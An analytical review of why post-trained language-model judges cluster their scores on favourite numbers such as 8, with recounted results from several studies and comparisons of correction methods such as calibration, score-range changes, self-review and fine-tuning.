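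The largest change was in Gemma's scores for English-to-German translations. Their kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128.17, and their correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08, which was no longer statistically significant. The kurtosis figures must be excess kurtosis, since some of the others are negative. A judge that used only two scores would reach 128 by giving the same score to all but about 8 of the 1,000 translations. Mistral's kurtosis on the same translations rose from 0.41 to 52.92, but its correlation with human scores also rose, from 0.11 to 0.20.

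Because the post-trained models' scores clustered near 8, as described earlier, their distributions had much the same shape for most language pairs. The shape of the human score distributions varied, with kurtosis ranging from −1.24 for Estonian–English to 1.48 for English–German. This difference is the best sign of numerical bias in the study, because a judge that responded to quality should have produced different distributions for different sets of translations. Translations from Nepali and Sinhala were exceptions, as their scores did not cluster heavily around one value.

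English–German is an extreme case. The paper doesn't count how often kurtosis and correlation rose, but a recount from its tables gives the following:

| Comparisons in which the figure rose | Gemma | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis, translation | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 15 of 28 |
| Kurtosis, grammar | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 of 12 |
| Kurtosis, word difficulty | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 30 of 36 |
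| Correlation, translation | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 24 of 28 |
| Correlation, grammar | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 of 12 |
| Correlation, word difficulty | 8 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 33 of 36 |

Kurtosis rose in 57 of the 76 comparisons, so the claim holds more often than not. But on translation, the source of the paper's main examples, it rose in just over half, and whether it rose depended almost entirely on the model. Accuracy usually improved. Correlation fell in four translation comparisons, all involving Gemma, and in four grammar comparisons, three of them involving Llama. These counts are not a statistical test, because the 76 comparisons involve only four pairs of models.

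A fall in kurtosis doesn't always mean the scores became more like human ones. Llama's kurtosis on Romanian–English translations went from 0.56 to −1.45 after post-training, while the human value was −0.16. A flat distribution has an excess kurtosis of about −1.2, so −1.45 suggests that Llama's scores fell into two groups. By the same recount, the post-trained model's kurtosis was further from the human value than the base model's in 21 of the 28 translation comparisons. In 14 of those the distribution had become more peaked, and in 7 flatter. Post-training therefore usually distorted the distribution of translation scores, but not always by concentrating the scores on one number.

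The paper gives Qwen's post-training kurtosis on English–German as 21.05 in one table and 4.21 in two others. The 21.05 looks like a copying error, since it is also Llama's value in the row above. Either way, kurtosis rises from the base model's 0.53.

### What kurtosis can miss

Averaging ten scores may make the base models look less biased than they are. If a model ignores the text and draws each score independently from the same distribution, averaging ten draws divides the excess kurtosis by ten. Suppose it answers 8 on 80% of its draws and chooses the other nine digits equally often. The excess kurtosis is 4.7 for single draws but only 0.47 for the averages, which would look unremarkable in the table of results. Averaging doesn't change the scores of a post-trained model that repeats the same digit ten times. The low kurtosis of the base models could therefore reflect noisy answers as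 well as a lack of favourite numbers. Sato and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest that the base models' apparent lack of bias may come from following instructions poorly and giving random scores.

The size of a kurtosis value is also hard to interpret. In the two-score example above, cutting the exceptions from 8 to 4 in 1,000 would roughly double the kurtosis, even though the judge's behavior would barely change. Gemma's 128 and Mistral's 53 both indicate extreme clustering, but they don't show that Gemma was more than twice as biased as Mistral.

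Sato and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and accuracy, for both translation and grammar, and infer that numerical bias lowers accuracy. The 28 post-trained results reproduce the translation figure if Qwen's English–German value is 4.21, so that correlation compares different models on different languages and leaves out the base models. Gemma and Mistral had the strongest clustering and were less accurate than Llama and Qwen in every language pair, but they may simply have been weaker judges.

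Comparing each model with its own base version avoids much of this problem. On translation, the correlation with human scores rose by an average of 0.08 in models whose kurtosis rose and 0.13 in models whose kurtosis fell. This difference seems to fit the idea that clustering reduces accuracy, but it depends on Gemma, and without Gemma it reverses, with gains of 0.16 and 0.13. Gemma is good evidence that severe clustering can accompany a loss of accuracy, but the other three models show no general loss on this task.

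Some of the clustering may be correct, because fluent translations may deserve an 8 more often. For each text, Sato and colleagues calculated the share of the ten samples that matched the judge's most common score for the whole dataset. On English–German, this share was higher for more fluent sentence pairs in three of the four models. Its correlation with perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, was −0.19 to −0.31 in those three models and zero in Gemma.

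### How post-training could narrow a judge's choice of scores

If post-training gives a model a favourite number, the effect should also appear when there is no text to grade. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models spread their answers fairly evenly. The post-trained versions gave 7 far too often, and their answers diverged from a uniform distribution by roughly ten times as much or more. Meta's own instruct model was the worst and answered 7 most of the time. But 7 was already the base models' most common answer, by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

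Their experiment also gives some indication of which stage matters, because three of the models came from successive stages of one open recipe, Tulu 3. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second also had DPO, and the third had both plus reinforcement learning. Of the post-trained models, the one with only supervised fine-tuning was closest to uniform in the single-number test.

West and Potts found a similar order when the models played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew their move probabilities. The percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost was −15 for the 70-billion-parameter base model, −21 after supervised fine-tuning and −34 after DPO. In hide-and-seek, however, supervised fine-tuning alone lowered the result from 51 to 6, and DPO lowered it further to −30, so preference tuning isn't the only stage that makes a model more predictable.

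The link between random-number preferences and grades is plausible but incomplete. Asato and colleagues found that correcting for a judge's random-number preferences usually improved its scores for summaries and sentence similarity, but helped little when it graded the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show when those preferences arose. The favourite number was also 7 in the random-number test but 8 in the translation scores, though the two studies used different models and scales.

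#### From less varied answers to clustered scores

A judge has numerical bias when its probability moves to the same score for texts of different quality. Less varied output for one text does not by itself mean the judge is biased, because it could put all its probability on one score for each text and still give different texts different scores.

Suppose a base model gives each text a score of either 6 or 8. The probability of an 8 is 0.6 for a mediocre text and 0.8 for a good one, so the mean scores are 7.2 and 7.6. Suppose post-training then raises each probability to the eighth power and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is equivalent to dividing the sampling temperature by eight. The mean scores become 7.92 and 8.00. Both texts now get an 8 nearly every time, and most of the difference between their mean scores has disappeared, although post-training added no new preference for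 8.

Sharpening can also improve a judge. If the base model had given 8 a probability of only 0.4 for the mediocre text, sharpening would have lowered that text's mean score from 6.8 to about 6.1 and made the two texts easier to distinguish. The effect depends on whether texts of different quality already have different most likely scores. This could explain why post-training made Gemma cluster its translation scores but raised Qwen's correlation with human scores on every language pair, though nobody has tested that explanation on these models.

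The sharpening can be severe. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for an even choice among options, instruction-tuned models picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases its logit exceeded the others by more than 14, making it over a million times as likely as any other option. Even at a temperature of 2, it would be about a thousand times as likely, so raising the temperature would hardly vary the answers. The study traces the effect to post-training for instruction-following.

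Evidence on which stage reduces diversity is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the stage depends on the model. It compared a "Think" line of models with an "Instruct" line that went through the same three stages. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line, averaged over 15 tasks. The 38% does not isolate the effect of instruction data on a base model, because the Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and had regained some diversity. DPO then removed more diversity from the Instruct line than from the Think line, which had less left. Reinforcement learning then raised diversity on most tasks in the Think line and reduced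 it further in the Instruct line.

Training also does not always make output too uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can be more varied than the target distribution, depending on the model and dataset. This makes the split in the translation results less surprising.

#### Raters' preference for typical text

Preference tuning could cause this sharpening because people tend to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that, among equally correct responses, annotators favour those to which a base model assigns a higher probability. This is called typicality bias. More data doesn't remove it, because a reward model that fits the annotators' preferences perfectly will have the same bias.

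A short derivation shows how such a preference would sharpen a model's output. In RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best possible trained model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the annotators' reward is true quality $q$ plus a bonus for typical text, so that $r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ for some $\alpha > 0$. Substituting this into the first formula gives

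$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When several answers have the same true quality, the second factor cancels out and the model's original probabilities are raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. The power of eight in the earlier example would require $\alpha$ to be seven times $\beta$. Developers often set $\beta$ well below 1, so even a mild preference for typical text can have a large effect.

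West and Potts provide some related evidence on what annotators reward. In a small contest, human annotators made 720 pairwise comparisons between four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two post-trained versions. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. The annotators' overall preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training on such preferences would favour pleasant, predictable poems.

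The derivation applies to answers that the preference data cover, and those probably include few cases in which a person chose between two bare scores, such as 7 and 8. Typicality bias would therefore cause numerical bias only if the sharpening that a model learns on ordinary answers carried over to digits. The random-number results are consistent with this, but they don't show that annotators' preferences caused the bias.

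#### Skewed scores in the training data

Supervised fine-tuning could create a favourite score more directly. If 60% of the scores in the training examples are 8 and the model can't tell good texts from bad ones, it minimises its loss by giving 8 a probability of 0.6 for every text. Sampling would then reproduce the training distribution, but taking the most likely score would give 8 every time. Any later sharpening of the distribution would also make 8 more frequent.

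Sato and colleagues describe numerical bias as a shift in labels caused by the post-training data. They also suggest that clustering was weaker for Nepali and Sinhala because those languages are rarer in the data. They had no access to the data, so they could not check this. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a successful check of this kind by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced an open model's tendency to write about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

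The two explanations predict different favourite numbers. Sharpening should make the base model's most likely score even more likely, as with the 7 in the random-number test, whereas skewed training data could make a different score the most likely. In the translation experiment, the base models' distributions varied between models and language pairs, while most of the post-trained ones clustered near 8. This suggests a shared cause in the four post-training datasets, but the models may also have learnt from ordinary text that 8 is a typical score for decent work.

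### The case for pretraining

A rival view is that models acquire their biases in pretraining and that later training only changes how those biases appear. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this on 32 cognitive biases. One is anchoring, in which a model's choice of percentage shifts towards an incidental number in the question. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers to prompts with and without the biasing element.

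To separate the effects of pretraining and instruction data, one study trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. Bias patterns should have been more similar among models trained on the same dataset if the instruction data caused the biases, or among models with the same base if pretraining did.

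The models grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. The score was 0.104 for groups with the same pretrained model, 0.028 for groups with the same instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on shared datasets. The strength of individual biases varied with the random seed, but the overall pattern largely held after averaging over seeds.

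A silhouette score of 0.104 indicates only loose grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so pretraining text may not explain the whole difference. In the main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and they tested instruction data without preference tuning. None of the 32 biases is a preference for certain scores.

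Their result also concerns which biases a model has, more than how strong they are. They report three of the biases for both models before and after the original fine-tuning. Only one of the six scores differed significantly from zero before fine-tuning, but all six did afterward. For instance, OLMo went from 0.00 to 0.53 on a measure of how much a conclusion's believability sways its judgment of an invalid argument. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by distinguishing latent bias, which comes from pretraining, from the bias a model displays. As in the scoring experiment, though, the base models may look unbiased partly because they answer erratically.

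The two accounts are compatible if pretraining determines which number a model favours and post-training determines how strongly the preference shows. The random-number results fit this well. Some of the base models in the scoring experiment also had peaked distributions. Llama's kurtosis on one Japanese grammar set was 8.01 before post-training and 9.10 after, so most of the concentration there cannot have come from post-training. The accounts differ on what new instruction data could achieve. If the preference comes from pretraining, changing the scores in the instruction data may weaken it without removing it.

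### Reward models built on three versions of Llama

The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues includes a comparison that bears on other judgment biases. Three of its reward models started from versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's instruct model and a Tulu 3 model that had gone through reinforcement learning. If post-training generally made judges more biased, the one built on the base model should have done best. It had the highest BSR:

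| Starting model | Accuracy (%) | BSR (%) | 95% interval for BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 79.3 | 26.6 | 24.9–28.4 |
| Instruct | 83.1 | 23.3 | 21.7–25.0 |
| Tulu 3 with reinforcement learning | 80.3 | 25.0 | 23.3–26.8 |

The differences are small and the intervals overlap, so these results are stronger evidence against a large increase in bias than for a reduction. The averages also combine increases and decreases. BSR for concrete-looking detail was 38.2% when starting from the base model, 18.9% from the instruct model and 14.8% from the Tulu model. For statements of the writer's race, it was 43.1%, 39.3% and 55.0%, respectively.

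The benchmark doesn't test numerical bias, so these results don't rule out post-training as a cause of it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that some of the most persistent biases, such as those towards length and attractive formatting, come from pretraining. The comparison doesn't isolate pretraining as the cause, because all three models went through reward-model training before the test, and that training may have added biases or removed earlier differences between the models.

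## How far can the bias be corrected without training?

Several methods reduce scoring bias without changing the judge's weights. Some change how a program turns the judge's output into a score, and others change the prompt. Because the weights stay the same, the judge follows every other instruction as well as it did before. A training method that weakens instruction-following somewhat is therefore only worth using if it corrects the bias clearly better than these methods do.

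### The mean score and the temperature

The simplest correction is to use the probability-weighted mean score instead of the mode, which requires no gold scores or tuning. Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known winner. Among pairs that tied on their most likely scores, the mean picked the better answer in 72% for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. Dropping the written reasoning as well increased the gain. Llama's accuracy rose from 69.6% with written reasoning and the mode to 79.3% with no reasoning and the mean. The same change raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.1% to 88.0%.

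Leaving out the reasoning can reduce accuracy. When Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for grading, chose the better of two answers instead of scoring them, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 75% to 33% without reasoning. The mean recovers differences hidden by a judge's favourite number if the judge still puts some probability on other scores, but it doesn't remove the preference for that number.

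Raising the temperature moves probability from the most likely score to the others. In the earlier invented example, where post-training raised each probability to the eighth power, a temperature of 8 would restore the original mean scores exactly. But a user doesn't know how much post-training sharpened the probabilities, and real post-training also changes which scores are likely. Sampling also adds noise. With ten draws per text, the estimated gap between the two texts' means would have a standard deviation of 0.4, as large as the gap itself.

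Sato and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on the English–German translations and the English grammar corrections. Higher temperatures lowered the kurtosis, especially in the models with the strongest clustering, but did not reliably improve accuracy. The correlation with human scores was highest at 1.0 for Gemma and at 0.7 for the other three models. As with the base models, some of the low kurtosis may reflect noisier answers.

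### Distribution calibration

A more targeted method gives less weight to the scores that the judge overuses. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the judge gives text $x$ the score $y$, $p(y)$ how often it gives that score overall, and $q(y)$ how often human graders give it. Distribution calibration replaces the judge's probabilities with

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

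If the judge gives an 8 to 60% of texts and people give it to 20%, every 8 counts for a third as much as before. Sato and colleagues estimated $p(y)$ from 1,000 samples and $q(y)$ by fitting a smooth curve to human scores. They then took a weighted average of the ten scores sampled for each text. The results before and after calibration were:

| Judge | Kurtosis, translation | Correlation, translation | Kurtosis, grammar | Correlation, grammar |
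|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 128.2 → 47.9 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 1.0 → 2.1 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Mistral | 52.9 → 3.4 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 8.5 → 0.1 | 0.25 → 0.30 |
| Llama 3 | 21.1 → 11.9 | 0.35 → 0.38 | 3.5 → 1.0 | 0.18 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2 | 4.2 → 2.7 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 2.2 → 8.2 | 0.37 → 0.35 |

Kurtosis fell in six of the eight cases. Correlation with human graders rose noticeably in two, fell noticeably in two and hardly changed in the rest. Kurtosis alone is therefore not enough to judge a remedy. The clearest example is Llama's grammar scores, which became much less clustered but lost nearly all their agreement with human graders.

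Gemma's translation scores show a limit of all calibration of this type, which can enlarge a difference between texts already in the judge's probabilities but can't create one. The weights depend on the score, not the text, so two texts with the same distribution before the correction have the same one afterwards. For example, if all ten samples for a text are 8, their weighted average is 8 whatever the weights.

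### Changing the score range

The third test by Sato and colleagues changed the scale in the prompt. The correlations with human scores were:

| Judge | Translation, 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 | Grammar, 1–5 | 0–9 | 1–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
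| Qwen2 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

Using the best score range for each case did better than calibration in six of the eight cases, and the paper calls it the most promising of the three methods. But the best range differs by model and task. Gemma did best with 1 to 100 on translation and 1 to 5 on grammar, while the original 0 to 9 was already best for Qwen on both tasks and for Llama on translation. Choosing the best of three ranges on the same texts used to measure the benefit also exaggerates it, since some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

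Low kurtosis did not reliably identify the best range. The 1-to-5 scale had the lowest kurtosis in seven of the eight cases but the highest correlation in only four, counting one tie. A user therefore needs some gold scores to choose a range. A new range may also just replace one overused score, such as 8, with another. Fujinuma found that on a scale from 2 to 6, the smaller Llama models mostly answered 4 and the smaller Qwen models mostly answered 2.

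### Correcting for random-number preferences

Asato and colleagues turn their random-number test into a correction for what they call the model's latent number bias. The method has four steps.

First, they had ChatGPT write 100 versions of a request for a random integer within the range of the scale, and kept the ten that the judge's model found least surprising. Second, they gave these prompts to the judge, took the probability of each permitted number and averaged over the prompts to get $P(y)$. A model without preferences would produce the uniform distribution $U(y)$, which is 0.2 for each of five scores. Third, they computed a correction for each number,

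$$B(y) = \log \frac{U(y)}{P(y)},$$

which is negative for numbers that the model produces too often and positive for those it produces too rarely. Finally, when the judge grades a text, they add $\lambda B(y)$ to the logit $l(y)$ of each score,

$$\tilde{P}(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(l(y) + \lambda B(y)\big),$$

and take the probability-weighted mean as the score. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and they chose it from values between 0.1 and 1 with the help of gold scores.

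Suppose a model asked for random numbers from 1 to 5 produces 4 half the time, 3 a fifth of the time and the other three a tenth of the time each. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the logit of 4 changes by $0.5 \times \ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.46$. The logits of 1, 2 and 5 rise by $0.5 \times \ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.35$, and that of 3 stays the same. Applied to the two summaries from the start, the correction gives:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
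|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A, before | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Summary A, after | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 3.57 |
| Summary B, before | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 4.06 |
| Summary B, after | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 4.15 |

The most likely score was 4 for both summaries and is now 3 for A and 5 for B. The gap between their mean scores grows from 0.43 to 0.58 because 4 now has less weight.

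There are two versions of the method. One uses the request for a random number alone, and the other puts the grading instructions in front of it. Asato and colleagues compared both with distribution calibration and with an older method, contextual calibration, which replaces the text with a placeholder such as "N/A" and measures which scores the judge then favours. They used five instruction-tuned judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The average rank correlations with human scores, multiplied by 100, were:

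| Task | No correction | Distribution calibration | Contextual calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers with task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 13.0 | 12.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Sentence similarity | 61.9 | 61.0 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Sentence relatedness | 56.3 | 55.8 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

The version with the task instructions raised the average on every task, but most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 7.5 to 47.0. The other four judges gained 2 points on average, mostly because of Gemma. Even after the correction, Llama was far less accurate than uncorrected Qwen2.5-14B (81.6), so a user with a judge that bad would do better to replace it.

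It is also unclear whether random numbers reveal more about the bias than a blank text does. The random-number method with task instructions did better than contextual calibration on two tasks and worse on the other two. Distribution calibration did slightly worse than no correction on all four, although it brought the judges' score distributions closer to the human ones each time.

#### Why the method fails on chatbot answers

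The correction brought almost no gain on chatbot answers, from 13.0 to 13.8. On that dataset's scale from 0 to 4, the human graders gave 4 most often, while every judge except Prometheus gave mostly 3. But the same models did not produce 3 especially often when generating random numbers, so the correction treated it as underused and made it even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' limited ability. Whatever the reason, the overuse of 3 in grading did not come from the preference that shows up in random numbers, which weakens random-number tests as evidence of where numerical bias comes from.

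The preferences are also less stable than the word "latent" implies. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest number on the scale, Gemma the lowest and the highest, and Qwen and Mistral usually 1, but the pattern changed with the range, and changed considerably when the grading instructions came first, so a user has to measure the bias again for each task. The strength of the correction, $\lambda$, is also hard to set. When the researchers allowed values up to 10, the average for summaries fell from 38.0 to 31.4, because the best value on the tuning texts was not the best on the test texts.

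### Subtracting a smaller model's scores

Contrastive decoding takes its estimate of the bias from a second model. Fujinuma had a judge and a smaller "assistant" model from the same family read the same prompt, and chose the score with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{judge}}(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{assistant}}(y \mid x).$$

If the judge and its smaller assistant model favour the same number, the subtraction removes part of that preference. With a 3-billion-parameter assistant, the rank correlation between Qwen2.5-14B's coherence scores and human scores, averaged over four five-point scales, rose from 0.392 to 0.438. With a 1-billion-parameter assistant, Llama-3.1-8B's correlation rose from 0.344 to 0.375.

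Nearly all of Qwen's gain came from the scales that start above 1. Its correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.43 on the 2-to-6 scale and from 0.34 to 0.40 on the 3-to-7 scale, but by less than 0.01 on the scales that start at 0 or 1. The method therefore adds little for someone who can use a 1-to-5 scale. Asato and colleagues used the same Qwen model to grade the coherence of summaries from the same collection on a 1-to-5 scale, and their correction raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.49.

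The assistant model has to have the judge's bias but not its ability. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to give a readable score about 98% of the time when asked to grade on its own, but its probabilities were still useful for the subtraction. When Fujinuma used the 7-billion-parameter model as the assistant instead, the 14-billion judge's correlation on the 1-to-5 scale fell from 0.47 to 0.28. The larger assistant can distinguish good summaries from bad ones, so subtracting its scores removes correct judgments along with the bias. Corrections based on random numbers or a blank text avoid this problem because their estimate of the bias doesn't depend on the text being graded.

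The method can also make results worse. Qwen2.5-7B's average correlation for relevance, another quality of the summaries, fell from 0.37 to 0.30, and on the scale from 2 to 6 it fell from 0.40 to 0.13. Fujinuma tuned $\lambda$ and a temperature for each combination of models, scale and criterion on the summaries of ten articles, which may be too few to find settings that carry over to new texts.

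### Remedies for prompt-induced shift

The corrections so far adjust for a bias toward particular numbers. If the judge instead favours a position in the rubric, a correction measured with the rubric in one order may be wrong when that order changes.

Averaging over the ten balanced orders that Xu and colleagues used to measure position bias largely cancels out a preference for any position. This needs neither logits nor gold scores, but it takes ten times as many runs.

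An option that takes less compute might be to measure the average effect of irrelevant prompt changes on the logits and subtract it. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) developed this idea for classification in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*. Suppose that formatting changes raise the logit of one answer by between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the text. Subtracting a constant 0.5 reduces the largest shift from 0.8 to 0.3. If the shifts ran from −0.5 to 0.5 instead, no constant would help. The method needs no gold labels, only a model that performs well under the original prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested it on base models that answered classification questions, so its value for judges that read a rubric is unknown.

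### Warnings and self-review

A user can also tell the judge about its bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two ways to do this on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. In bias-aware prompting, the prompt describes the bias before the judge decides. In self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, then examines it for signs of the bias and decides again. Each of the seven tests had 500 items and concerned a judgment bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for confident wording. In every test, the judge chose between answers, so the tests provide no evidence that a warning such as "you give too many 8s" would spread out a judge's scores.

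Self-review improved the result in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The largest gain was for Gemma, whose accuracy when the wrong answer was longer rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. In a recount of the paper's results, the warning helped in 13 combinations, made no difference in one and hurt in seven, so it was less reliable than the paper's description of "consistent improvements" suggests. It made all three judges slightly worse at resisting attractive formatting.

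The warning worked best against false authority. For this test, a language model added invented citations to wrong answers and removed any citations from right ones. Claude chose correctly in 78.8% of cases with an ordinary prompt, 84.4% after self-review and 90.6% with the warning. Of Claude's 106 initially wrong verdicts, self-review corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In a typical self-review failure, the judge identified the citation as invented and the claim as false but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

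A user may not know which bias to name. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias", the average gain was a little over half as large as when the prompt named the bias. For length bias, accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named it.

In all of these tests except the position test, the cue favoured the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have scored well. Such a judge would do badly on answers whose citations are genuine. Testing for this requires a second set of items in which the cue favours the better answer, and the study has no such set.

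### External bias detectors

Another approach leaves the judge unchanged and trains a second model to review its verdicts. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, fine-tuned bias detectors of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 1,670 examples in which a stronger model had explained whether a verdict was biased. In use, the detector reads the judge's verdict and writes an analysis. If it finds bias, the judge receives the analysis and decides again. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

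Across eight judges and four biases, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points and consistency by 10.9 points. Consistency is the share of items that a judge gets right both with and without the biasing cue. Much of the gain in accuracy came from the length test, in which the correct option was a bare final answer to a mathematics problem, about 2 tokens long, and the wrong option was a full solution of about 139 tokens. This test is odd because a judge might reasonably prefer the option that shows some working.

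Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on this test rose from 20% to 92%, but its consistency reached only 44%. It was therefore right on at most 52% of the original pairs, in which both options had similar lengths. Cancelling the effect of length could not alone have made the judge so much more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals, so the detector must also have steered it towards the right answer or towards the short one.

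Yang and colleagues checked for the second possibility with extra test sets in which the longer answer, or the one with majority support, was always correct. A detector trained only to output "biased" or "unbiased" failed on most of these items and got none of the length items right. The detector trained on written explanations remained accurate.

However, the detector transferred poorly to newer judges. Yin and colleagues found that it did worse than an ordinary prompt in five of nine cases involving biases it hadn't been trained on. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though its training had covered position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

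### What each method requires

Most of these methods need either the judge's token probabilities or gold scores for tuning:

| Method | Token probabilities | Gold scores | Changes what the judge is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the distribution | Yes, or repeated samples | No | No |
| Higher temperature | No | To choose the value | No |
| Distribution calibration | No, samples are enough | Yes | No |
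| New score range | No | To choose the range | Yes |
| Random-number correction | Yes | To choose $\lambda$ | No |
| Contrastive decoding | Yes, from two models | To choose $\lambda$ and the temperature | No |
| Averaging over rubric orders | No | No | Only the order |
| Warning or self-review | No | No | Yes |
| External detector | No | To train the detector | Yes |

Leaving the weights unchanged protects general instruction-following, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow the rubric. For example, a warning to disregard citations contradicts a rubric that rewards well-sourced answers. Correcting the logits changes the score after the judge has written its reasoning, so the score may no longer match the reasoning.

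A team that fine-tunes a judge usually has hundreds or thousands of gold scores, which it could also use to choose a score range, a value of $\lambda$ or a better judge. If the team compares its fine-tuned judge only with an untuned one that reports its most likely score, it would credit training with gains that these other methods might have achieved.

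## Can supervised fine-tuning reduce the bias?

Supervised fine-tuning can counter a bias through the training examples or the loss function. Most attempts so far have changed the examples to reduce judgment biases in comparisons, such as a preference for long answers. The work on loss functions deals with scores directly, but it was meant to improve accuracy, and its main results don't include numerical bias. The evidence on scoring bias is therefore mostly indirect.

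### Swapped answers and missing references

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, fine-tuned Vicuna, an early open chat model, in sizes of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. They trained it on GPT-4's scores for 100,000 pairs of answers and its explanations of those scores. The judge reads a question and two answers, scores each answer and can then explain its scores.

To reduce position bias, Zhu and colleagues used swap augmentation, which copies a training example, reverses the order of its two answers and exchanges the scores to match. Each answer then appears in both positions with the same score, so its position no longer helps to predict the score. When the smallest model was trained on 3,500 examples, swapping raised consistency, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders, from 73.5% to 78.9%. The share in which the judge chose whichever answer came first fell from 19.8%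 to 15.3%. Training on 10,000 examples without swapping brought consistency to 78.3%, so swapping improved it about as much as nearly tripling the data.

Having the judge write its explanation before the scores also reduced its lean towards the first answer by two thirds. It favoured the first answer in 15.1% of pairs and the second in 10.6%, compared with 19.8% and 6.7% when the scores came first. But the judge was hardly more consistent overall, so much of the bias seems to have turned into noise.

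Another technique, reference drop, trains judges to work both with and without reference answers, because judges trained on only one format did worse on the other. Zhu and colleagues randomly replaced some training examples that had a reference with versions that had none. The judge trained on this mixture agreed with GPT-4 on 76.9% of pairs without a reference and 80.4% of pairs with one. Judges trained on a single format reached 75.9% and 80.2% in their own format, so the mixture did not reduce agreement in either format. This is the closest precedent for training a judge on varied scoring prompts.

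The techniques seem to have helped less with the full training data. The paper gives results for judges trained with and without them, tested without references. In percent, they were:

| Model size | Consistency, plain data | Consistency, with techniques | Agreement with GPT-4, plain data | Agreement, with techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 82.6 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 81.1 |
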